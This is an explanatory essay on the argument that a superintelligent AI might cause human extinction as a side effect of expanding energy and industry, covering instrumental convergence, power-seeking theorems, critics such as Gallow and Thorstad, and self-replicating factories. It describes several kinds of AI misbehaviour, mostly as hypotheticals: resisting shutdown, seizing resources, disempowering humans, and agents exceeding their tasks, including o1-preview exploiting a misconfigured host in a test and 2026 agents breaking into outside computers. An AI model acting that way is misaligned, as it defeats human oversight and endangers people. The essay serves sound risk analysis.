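# Human extinction as a side effect of large-scale construction by superintelligent AI

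## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Some writers on artificial intelligence see a serious danger that AI could cause human extinction as a side effect of large-scale construction. In this hypothetical scenario, an AI system much more capable than people, with no aims concerning them, builds so many power plants, factories or solar collectors that Earth can no longer support human life and everyone dies.

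The claim is about a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science, engineering and strategy. This superintelligence is indifferent, meaning that its goals give no weight to whether humans live. Saying that it "wants" a result means that its choices steer towards that result across many circumstances, whether or not it feels anything. Most versions of the claim also involve an AI takeover, in which humans lose control of the world to one or more AI systems, since people who still had control would presumably stop the construction before it killed them.

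Self-replicating machines are machines, or whole automated industries, that can build working copies of themselves from raw materials. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its light; "Dyson sphere" is an older, looser name for it. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the power they use. According to slides from the SETI Institute (2018), a type II civilisation uses the whole output of a star like the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, or some forty trillion times humanity's 10¹³. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and favours the fastest possible growth of technology, AI and energy use. Its writers treat climbing the Kardashev scale as a goal, which makes their views relevant to the argument about what the climb would do to people.

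### Side effect, raw material, rival

An AI could cause human deaths in three quite different ways, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

Building on a large scale can change the conditions people depend on. Power plants and factories give off heat, solar collectors in space can block sunlight, and machinery can cover farmland. People could die because the air is too hot or their crops get no light, even if the AI never physically attacks anyone.

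The living world could also serve as raw material, since plants, soil, seawater and human bodies all contain elements that a builder might use. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle describe an extreme case called "global ecophagy", in which tiny self-replicating robots convert all the planet's biomass into more robots. Human bodies would add almost nothing to such a project. All living people together weigh roughly 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, and Jupiter's mass is about five million billion times greater. If people died this way, it would be mainly because the AI used up the planet's surface, rather than because it needed the atoms in their bodies.

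Lastly, an AI could kill people deliberately because they stood in its way. Humans might switch it off, or build a second superintelligence with other goals that would compete for the same resources. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) separates this motive from the previous one: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

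Only the removal of a rival needs hostility, in the sense of a plan that works by harming people. If humans somehow survived whatever the AI did, an AI building power plants would lose nothing, and one using the biosphere as material would lose only the few atoms in their bodies. An AI trying to remove a rival would have failed, because its purpose was to make people unable to interfere. Even then it need not hate anyone, and it could achieve its purpose by disarming people instead of killing them. Summarising Bostrom's argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher describes the two cases without hostility by saying that humans are "either made of resources or reliant on resources" that the AI could use. Side-effect extinction, the death of all humans through an activity that aims at something else, covers both.

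An AI that still feared human interference might kill people before it started building, so they would already be dead by the time heat from its factories became lethal. But AI Impacts, a research group, points out that AI systems need electricity and humans run the power plants, so an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably destroy itself too. The side-effect claim therefore best fits an AI that already has its own industry and no longer needs or fears people.

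Extinction is also a much stronger claim than mass death. It means that no one is left anywhere, including in bunkers, submarines and polar stations. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 80 million, and one that killed 99.99 per cent would leave 800,000, which might well be enough to rebuild the population. Unlike a war or a pandemic, construction need not die down on its own. If it continues, survivors in shelters face worse conditions each year, with no recovery ahead. But if it stopped partway, it could leave billions dead and the rest alive. The claim therefore requires construction to go beyond what the best-protected people on Earth can survive, and to stay beyond it for longer than their supplies last.

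### Where the idea comes from

Stories about civilisations that rebuild their planetary systems for energy date from the 1930s, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*. The physicist Freeman Dyson turned the idea into a scientific argument in 1960 in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a short report in *Science* about how astronomers might detect aliens. He assumed that supplies of matter and energy ultimately limit any technically advanced species. With growth of 1 per cent a year, he noted, population and industry would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. In a solar system like ours, the mass of Jupiter and the Sun's entire output could support that growth, and taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. He concluded that such a species would end up living in an artificial biosphere around its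 star, and that astronomers should look for the infrared radiation from its waste heat.

Dyson did not offer this as a forecast for humanity ("I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system"), and AI plays no part in the paper. He called the sphere "a little joke" in a 2008 interview quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022). A more important difference from the later argument is that Dyson's builders lived in what they built, so they had every reason to make it habitable. An AI does not need breathable air or mild temperatures, so Dyson's reasoning gives it no reason to preserve a biosphere.

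The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out the logic of a machine that reproduces in the late 1940s. His design has a constructor that builds whatever a stored description specifies, and a copier that puts a duplicate of the description in the new machine so that it can reproduce too. If industry can grow this way, human population no longer limits how fast it grows, and Dyson's 3,000 years is no longer a natural timescale. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about building with single molecules, warned that artificial replicators might crowd out or consume living things.

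The best-known sentence on the subject comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." He wrote the paper as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), and the draft is dated 31 August 2006. The sentence follows a scenario in which an AI obtains molecular manufacturing within about a week and can then rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky presented the AI's route to that ability as his own speculation. Taken literally, the sentence describes people as raw material, and the surrounding passage makes the broader point that rearranging everything is fatal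 to people unless the AI specifically takes them into account.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named the construction version "infrastructure profusion", a failure in which an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal, at humanity's expense. In one of his examples, which Danaher recounts, the designers ask only for an evaluation of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and the AI converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. Danaher wrote that outlandish possibilities may or may not become probable once a superintelligence exists, and that he found it hard to say what standard a reader should apply.

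Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's website, under the heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the most likely result of a rush to smarter-than-human AI is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit ...". They add that the book's title does not express complete certainty. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs do not care about people at all and put the world's resources to their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

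### Why intelligence would not bring concern for people

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care about nothing except the digits of pi. People often expect wisdom and kindness to grow with intelligence, but by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The standard objection draws on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. On this view, a mind that excels at discovering truths would discover the moral ones too, and to understand them fully is to be motivated by them. Bostrom replies that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will fall on a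 Tuesday. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still plan brilliantly around it. The reply works, though partly because it defines intelligence narrowly, and it shows only that such minds are possible. The economist Bryan Caplan, answering a list of theses from Yudkowsky, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though Caplan (2016) found the rest of that thesis too full of jargon to judge. The orthogonality thesis does not establish how likely an indifferent superintelligence is, given the ways companies really train AI systems.

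### The argument in five premises

With these pieces in place, the case for side-effect extinction looks like this:

1. A superintelligent AI wants far more energy and matter than humanity uses today.
2. It can build on the scale needed to get them.
3. Building on that scale makes Earth uninhabitable unless the builder takes care to prevent this.
4. The AI does not take that care.
5. Humans cannot stop it.

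If all five hold, everyone dies. Each of them can fail while the other four stand.

The AI's goals might be modest, need few resources, or concern only the near future. The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" (quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes on Bostrom's book). Pinker in effect accepts the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence does not determine goals, and infers that intelligence does not produce a goal of conquest. Defenders of premise 1 answer that the AI does not need a goal of conquest, because energy and matter help with almost any goal.

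Premise 2 could fail if a superintelligence stayed dependent on mines, factories and power grids that people run, or if self-replicating industry proved much harder to build than its proponents suppose. Premise 3 depends on physics and engineering, and fails if the AI can get what it wants from equipment that sits far from Earth and leaves the planet enough sunlight. Premise 4 fails if the AI cares about people even slightly, whether because its designers succeeded or by luck, or if it has some practical reason to keep them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both possibilities in the online *Resources for Chapter 5* of their book, where they write that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount and that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. Premise 5 could fail if people noticed the danger in time and shut the system down, if they never built it, or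 if they had other AI systems capable of restraining it.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all five at about 33 per cent. That condition matters because the premises are not independent. An AI that can build a planet-sized industry would probably also be hard to stop, so anyone who accepts premise 2 should raise their estimate for premise 5. Even if a premise is false, humans would not necessarily be safe. An AI with modest goals might still kill them as rivals, and an AI that took care of Earth might still hold all the power.

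A Lawfare review of the 2025 book calls its central thesis unproven and lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is (giving an AI the goals its designers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first question mainly concerns premises 1 and 4, and the second mainly concerns premises 2 and 5. None concerns premise 3, which calculation can best test.

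## Why would a superintelligence want so much energy and matter?

Premise 1 is that a superintelligent AI wants far more energy and matter than humanity uses today. Its defenders rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Most people want money, whatever else they want. Similarly, an AI that wants to win at chess and an AI that wants to cure cancer might both have a use for more electricity. The premise therefore doesn't require anyone to build an AI that wants energy or matter for its own sake.

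### Why more is nearly always useful

In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) described several "drives" that he expected in advanced AI systems of any design. He used the word to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that an AI that can rewrite its own program has reason to remove inconsistent preferences, because they waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can spend a fortune on travel and never end up better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way behaves as if it had a utility function, a numerical score for every outcome, and chose whatever gives the highest expected score. Omohundro applies this idea to a robot that only wants to play good chess.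 The robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also want space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), since having more of them helps with almost any goal.

A later text on Omohundro's website, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), lists ways to get resources that others already hold, from trade to theft and murder. It adds "on a positive note" that such systems would also develop solar and fusion energy. For extinction as a side effect, this energy development is the worrying part, because an AI can build new power plants without being in conflict with anyone. Greater efficiency would not remove the demand for energy. If a robot wants to win as many games as possible and halves the energy it uses per game, it can play twice as many.

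Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with mature technology could turn energy and matter into almost anything it valued, including faster thinking, backup copies, defences or simulated lives. It could therefore want more than the computing power needed to run its own mind, even if it had no rivals and so lacked the desire for status that often leads people to accumulate wealth. Expansion would also take little effort, because an AI that can build a self-copying space probe can reach much of the universe after one successful launch. Bostrom added that an AI without this technology, or one facing competitors of similar power, might not find expansion worthwhile.

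### What one more unit of energy is worth

How much an AI gains from extra energy depends on the shape of its goal. Suppose three AIs each start with 10¹³ watts, about what humanity uses, and each could expand until it captured the Sun's whole output of 4 × 10²⁶ watts.

A superintelligence might want as many chess wins as possible and value each win equally. If wins rise in proportion to energy, its utility is linear in energy, so it would value the last watt as much as the first. It would keep building energy collectors as long as each new one brought in more energy than it took to build and run.

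Another AI has logarithmic utility, U = ln E, where E is its power supply in watts. It values every doubling equally, so going from 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹³ watts is worth as much as going from half the Sun's output to all of it. An extra watt adds about 1/E to its utility, an amount that shrinks as E grows but never reaches zero. If expansion had no downsides or risks, this AI would also take the Sun's entire output.

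The linear and logarithmic AIs differ in how much risk they will accept. Suppose each has half the Sun's output and can try to double it, but the attempt has a probability p of failing and leaving it with only 10¹³ watts. The linear AI goes ahead if p is below about 50 per cent. For the logarithmic AI, success adds ln 2, or 0.69, while failure subtracts ln(2 × 10¹³), or 30.6, so it goes ahead only if p is below about 2.2 per cent. The logarithmic AI becomes this cautious only as its power supply grows. At 2 × 10¹³ watts, it would still accept a 50 per cent risk of falling back to 10¹³ watts for a chance to double its supply.

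The remaining AI's goal is to complete a single task with the highest possible probability. Bostrom's example is an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it can count them again, then build better instruments and recount. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it has made a mistake, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, and the tenth by about one part in a hundred billion. If it has no other use for its energy, it keeps checking and gathering resources to check with. However, a tiny downside to checking would stop it. For example, if each check had a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining a paperclip, it would stop after seven checks.

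A deadline would limit an AI's resource gathering more firmly. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so any time spent gathering resources would delay the delivery. Merely caring less about the distant future is a less reliable limit. If rewards lose 5 per cent of their value each year, a gain a century away is worth only 0.6 per cent of the same gain today, which makes slow projects unattractive. But as Bostrom notes, discounting reduces the value of the resources needed to send out a probe in the far future by the same factor as the benefit, so it gives the AI no reason to stop expanding at some later date.

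Even an AI that cared only about what happened on its home planet might expand beyond it, because it could use outside resources to work out the best arrangement of the planet and to defend it. It would stay on the planet only if neither more computing nor more defence could help it achieve its goal, or if it had some reason to consider distant construction undesirable.

In these examples, whether the AI seeks more energy depends less on how greedy it is than on how easily and safely it can get it. Someone who accepts premise 2, that the AI can build on a vast scale, should therefore also find premise 1 more plausible.

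### Would a trained AI stop early?

An AI might have a goal that it could achieve completely with a few gigawatts of power, and then stop. Decision theorists call an agent that settles for any good-enough outcome a satisficer, and one that seeks the best outcome it can get a maximiser. Yudkowsky argues that AI companies are unlikely to produce a superintelligence that stops early, and that a satisficer might not remain one.

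Yudkowsky points out that companies want systems that solve hard problems. Training that rewards solutions also rewards the habits behind them, such as noticing errors, backtracking and trying another route. His main example is o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, which had to break into a program during a security test and retrieve hidden text. A fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface on the machine hosting the test, and used it to start a fresh copy of the program with a command that printed the text. Yudkowsky adds that if a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call that a failure and build another.

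The o1-preview episode supports part of this. A system that OpenAI had trained to solve problems found a solution its testers had not foreseen, which involved gaining more control over a computer. But it took only what the task needed, and the task was complete once it had the text. Yudkowsky also compares such systems to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. Stockfish never tries to get a faster computer, because it searches only chess moves. Such persistence shows how a system pursues a goal, but not whether more energy would always serve that goal, as premise 1 requires.

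The selection argument is harder to dismiss because one ambitious AI among many modest ones could be enough. But customers would also reject an AI that commandeered equipment, so companies have a commercial reason to train for restraint as well as persistence. Yudkowsky allows that such training might hold on problems like those the AI was trained on. He expects it to fail once an AI is clever enough to reflect on what its trainers did to it, though nobody has been able to test this on a superintelligence.

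He argues that a satisficer, which seeks only a good-enough outcome, could get one by building a maximiser. Similarly, a very lazy person who could create hard-working genies might find that doing so took the least effort. As stated, the argument shows only that a satisficer may build a maximiser. It has no particular reason to, because many other plans are also good enough.

Repeated decisions make the argument stronger. Suppose a satisficer picks at random among acceptable plans, and one plan in a thousand creates a maximiser that it cannot later control. The chance of creating such a maximiser is 0.1 per cent for one decision, but about 63 per cent over a thousand independent decisions. Designers could try to prevent this by making the AI count the energy its creations use as part of its own budget. They would then have to define "its creations" so that a superintelligence could not find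 an exception, and make sure training instilled that definition.

Yudkowsky also doubts that training would leave an AI with only one goal. If it has a hundred, a single open-ended one could give it a use for every additional unit of energy. The other ninety-nine would give it a reason to hold back only if the construction interfered with them. If they were all satisfied, or had nothing to do with Earth, the AI would keep building to serve the open-ended goal. This seems to be his best argument for premise 1, because it does not require the AI to be ambitious in general. Its weak point is the assumption that training would leave at least one open-ended goal.

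### What the power-seeking theorems prove

These arguments are informal. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and each state pays it a reward. A reward function specifies how much each state pays. The agent plays perfectly, always following a policy that earns the most reward in the long run. Turner and colleagues then define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best that the agent could achieve from there:

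POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the largest total reward available from state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an AI can either shut down for good or keep running and settle permanently in one of two rooms. Each of these three end states gets a random reward between 0 and 1. The average reward for shutting down is 1/2. If the AI keeps running, it can pick the better of the two rooms, which gives an average reward of 2/3, so it has more power when it is running.

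Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three end states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four, so a patient AI prefers to keep running in four cases out of six. With 999 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one case in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when one branch of the future contains a copy of everything another branch offers, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. If the larger branch also contains something extra worth having, more rearrangements favour it than favour the smaller.

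Even in this model, extra options bring diminishing returns. The best of nine rooms is worth 0.90 on average, and the best of ninety-nine is worth 0.99. An AI would take the other ninety rooms if doing so required no sacrifice, but it would not give up much to get them.

The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents. They also acknowledge that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the whole situation, and that trained systems rarely act optimally.

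It also isn't always best to head for the state with the most power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3. The action that leads to more power is best for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. Similarly, an AI might forgo a solar system's energy and matter if what it wanted was close at hand.

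### How much the critics take away

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have randomly chosen desires, and asks what it would then do. He first objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that resources would be valuable to have to the conclusion that an AI would pursue them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not trying to become a billionaire, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. One might reply that a superintelligence could get resources far more easily. He answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small has already assumed something about the AI's desires. For example, an AI devoted to calculating the digits of pi might hate to interrupt its calculations to gather resources.

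Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Some biases appear in more complex decisions. The AI leans towards actions that leave less to chance, though only slightly in his example, where it picks three options with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. It also tends to preserve its desires and prefers choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards gaining resources or surviving. An AI with random desires might well prefer Russian roulette to a safe option if surviving the game led to further choices and the safe option did not.

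The result about one-off choices has little bearing on energy. People and machines gather resources to be better placed for later decisions, and a one-off choice has no later decisions. When Gallow models a sequence of choices, he finds a bias towards keeping more choices available, and energy usually helps with that. But he is right that an action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. A person asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

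Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence. He finds that power is a convergent goal, but that one often cannot rank an AI's options by power without knowing its final goals, since a factory and a library, for example, might give power over different things. This difficulty shrinks for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An option that would let an AI bring about any outcome is at least as good as the alternatives for every final goal, because the AI could use it to get whatever they offered. The superintelligence in the extinction argument is this kind of agent, so Tarsney's result supports premise 1 more than his general caution suggests. He does not endorse the wider case, and says he is unsure how much weight to give it.

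Tarsney and Gallow reach different results partly because Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, while Gallow's may also care about how it spends its time before then. If an agent can have random desires about every detail of a history, almost any behaviour serves some desire. Real AI systems don't have random desires of either kind. If a company trains a system to produce results, whatever steps it takes, the system becomes more like Tarsney's agent. Training it to follow rules along the way as well makes it more like Gallow's, except that the company chooses many of the rules.

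The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case for catastrophe requires AIs to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. It is not enough that power is useful to them or that they pursue some of it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

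An AI that is indifferent by definition lacks those scruples, so this part of the objection bears on premise 4, whether the AI takes care of people. The question of degree does bear on premise 1. An AI could want somewhat more electricity without wanting a star's whole output, and the argument requires that the AI keep gaining more than it gives up all the way to the larger amount.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) had already raised five challenges to the formal results. The later paper raises three against Turner and colleagues. One is that their proof is about avoiding shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe first has to show that AIs would aim at something that disempowers humanity.

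Another objection is a puzzle called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep. The AI can move freely among these states but can never leave. Dreamland now holds more options than the outside world, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. Either a real AI would do this, which gives its designers an easy way to make it safe, or it would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

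Thorstad's last challenge is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. If an AI assigns 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to everything else, it shuts down, no matter how many rearrangements of those numbers would keep it running. The theorem helps predict behavior only if training resembles shuffling those values. Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. These objections seriously weaken the theorems as forecasts, but they have less force against Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal argument, which is about what energy can do and does not depend on counting states.

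### Evidence from existing AI systems

Some small trained agents have gathered more resources than they had a use for. Thorstad describes one that learned to collect keys and open chests in a game. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where there were many trees, and in new surroundings it chopped so fast that it cleared the forest.

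Training had apparently led both agents to pursue a means (keys or timber) for its own sake. Neither reasoned that it would serve some further goal. An AI could come to want energy in the same way, and the limits on instrumental goals would then constrain it much less. Unlike the milk-delivering AI, an AI that wants electricity for its own sake always has a use for more.

Thorstad thinks larger systems are less likely to make such mistakes, because they learn from text about nearly every area of human life. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models can identify what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about how a system would act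 while pursuing a difficult task with real power. In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases in which agents went well beyond their assigned tasks, sometimes by breaking into other organisations' computers.

Incidents of this kind are evidence against the idea that an AI will stay within its instructions if it understands them, but they reveal little about how much energy and matter an AI would seek. The agents were trying to get things like a hidden text or a test score, and extra energy was of little use once they had succeeded. None of them could build a power plant, so their behaviour cannot show whether an AI that could build one would stop at one or build a million.

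## How fast could self-replicating machines multiply, and what would they consume?

Premise 2 is that a superintelligence could build on the scale it needed. Industry today grows by a few per cent a year, partly because people have to build, run and repair it. Machines that built more machines could multiply much faster, at a rate that depends on whether they can copy themselves completely, how long each copy takes and what each copy consumes.

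### How a machine can copy itself

An old argument holds that no machine can fully copy itself. It would need a description of itself to work from, but the description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann showed how to avoid this in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and artificial muscles. It has four components:

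- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts around it.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on and off in the right order.
- The stored description, φ(A + B + C), is a tape that lists the steps for building A, B and C.

To reproduce, C first has B copy the tape. C then feeds one tape to A, which follows the instructions and builds a new A, B and C. Finally, C attaches another tape to the new machine and separates it from the parent. In von Neumann's version, B turns one tape into two, and A destroys the tape it reads. The offspring gets the other, so the parent has none left and can't reproduce again. The book's editor points out that if B made three tapes instead, the parent could keep one.

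The tape describes A, B and C but not itself, so the endless chain of descriptions never starts. The machine has to both follow the tape's instructions and copy the tape. If it only followed the instructions, its offspring would have no tape and could never reproduce, and if it only copied the tape, it would never build a new machine. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that biologists later found the same arrangement in living cells. Ribosomes follow genetic instructions to build proteins, while enzymes called DNA polymerases copy the DNA without acting on what it encodes.

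Von Neumann also noticed that the tape can describe an extra machine, D, that plays no part in reproduction. Each generation then builds a D as well as a copy of itself. If D is a solar collector, the number of collectors grows as fast as the number of factories. He thought there was a minimum complexity, perhaps millions of parts, below which machines can only make things simpler than themselves. Above it, he said, the process can become "explosive".

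Von Neumann's proof is about the logic of self-replication and leaves out much of the engineering. He set aside the problem of fuel, and his machine finds its parts ready-made, whereas a real factory has to start with rock. He admitted that by starting from finished parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half.

### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, NASA sponsored a ten-week study. In its proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), one team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon. The factory would use only local materials and eventually build copies of itself.

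Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a "seed" factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. Robots melt the lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a basalt floor, while others dig a circular pit around the site. Chemical plants separate the soil into useful elements, and other machines cast and cut these into parts and assemble them. The site starts out 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells, and uses about 1.7 megawatts. In a year the seed makes 100 tonnes of its own components. Its full description is about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card.

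The seed's 100-tonne mass and one-year replication time are rough figures. The team chose the mass partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and partly because some of the chemical equipment works poorly at a smaller scale. The replication time was a trial value. Freitas and Zachary call their numbers "crude estimates" and the design a proof of principle, and their estimates of the power the seed needs range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

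The hardest problem is achieving closure, which means that the system can supply everything it needs to copy itself. It needs enough matter, energy and information, and it must produce every part in the numbers and at the speed required. *Are self replicating machines feasible* stresses that the system must also make all the tools that make the parts. Making a missing part may require a new machine, which contains other parts that the system can't make.

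Freitas and Zachary give a test for whether this process ends. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of r new kinds. If r is 0.5, the list grows to 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, which adds up to 2,000. If r is 0.95, the total is 20,000. If r is 1 or more, the list never stops growing, so the factory can't be finished.

Earlier studies of space manufacturing, which did not aim at full replication, concluded that a system could make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed. The rest would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Even 4 per cent becomes a serious limit as the system grows, because one that adds a million tonnes a year would have to import 40,000 tonnes a year. A later proposal, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, therefore starts with equipment that makes only some of its own parts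 and gradually becomes able to make the rest over about 20 years. People control the equipment remotely at first. The plan needs as little as 12 tonnes of cargo landed on the Moon and ends with at least 156 tonnes of equipment.

An AI on Earth would have an easier start than a seed factory on the Moon, because the world economy already makes all its own machines, though it still needs people to do so. The AI could replace human workers one industry at a time and use existing chip factories until it could build its own. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, but an AI that controlled most of the world's industry wouldn't need a small one.

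It would still need suitable raw materials. Freitas and Zachary measure this with an extraction ratio for each element n:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the finished machine, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the factory manages to extract. For example, if an element makes up 1 per cent of the machine and 0.1 per cent of the soil, and the factory recovers half of it, the ratio is 20, so the factory must dig up 20 tonnes of soil for each tonne of machinery. If the factory can extract all its elements from the same soil, the element with the highest ratio determines how much it must dig. A machine built from common elements therefore needs less mining to reproduce, which gives a designer reason to avoid rare ones.

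### What repeated doubling does

If N₀ machines double in number every T years, then after t years there are

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

The table shows what happens over ten years if nothing runs out.

| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Growth | A 100-tonne factory becomes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Five years | 2 | 4 times | 400 tonnes |
| One year | 10 | 1,024 times | 102,400 tonnes |
| One month | 120 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ times | 1.3 × 10³⁸ tonnes, nearly 70 billion times the Sun's mass |

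The last row is impossible because a 100-tonne factory that doubled every month would match the mass of the Moon in about five years, and would run short of material or energy long before the decade was over. Growing from the seed's 1.7 megawatts to the Sun's whole output takes about 68 doublings, or 340 years at the slowest rate in the table, 68 years at the middle rate and less than six years at the fastest. Even 340 years is far shorter than the 3,000 years in Dyson's example.

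The formula assumes that each factory works only on its own copy, but Freitas and Zachary point out that factories can cooperate on a single copy, which then starts work sooner. With N factories, the next one takes only 1/N of a year, and the total multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of 2. On this basis, they calculate that the lunar factory could produce about a million tonnes a year after ten years and more than four billion after 18, roughly the world's annual industrial output when they wrote.

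*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that growth would slow as replicators wore out, and that their owners might also slow it by switching them to other work. Wear has the smaller effect, because most machines in a fast-growing population are new. If the population doubles every year, fewer than one in a thousand is over ten years old. By contrast, if factories switch half their effort to building solar collectors, their own numbers take about twice as long to double.

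Geometry can also slow growth. As a cluster of factories spreads over flat ground, the ones in the middle run out of soil, and only those at the edge can keep expanding. The area then grows with the square of time instead of exponentially. Freitas and Zachary reply that the outer factories can send materials inwards. This is possible, but part of the industry must then be roads, pipes and vehicles, and that part grows with distance.

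### Could Earth's industry double every year?

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes three stages in which AI might speed up physical production. At first, AI systems tell human workers what to do. Forethought guesses that this could double each worker's output, triple firms' output through better management, and double the number of people doing manual work. Together, these changes might raise physical output about tenfold, but only once. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, so the more robots there are, the faster production grows. In the third, manufacturing moves to very small machines, which can reproduce faster because there is less to build in each copy.

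Forethought estimates the doubling time at the start of the second stage in two ways, assuming today's machinery and plentiful AI to run it. One starts from the output of American manufacturers, who in 2022 produced value equal to about half of their physical capital. If all of this value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

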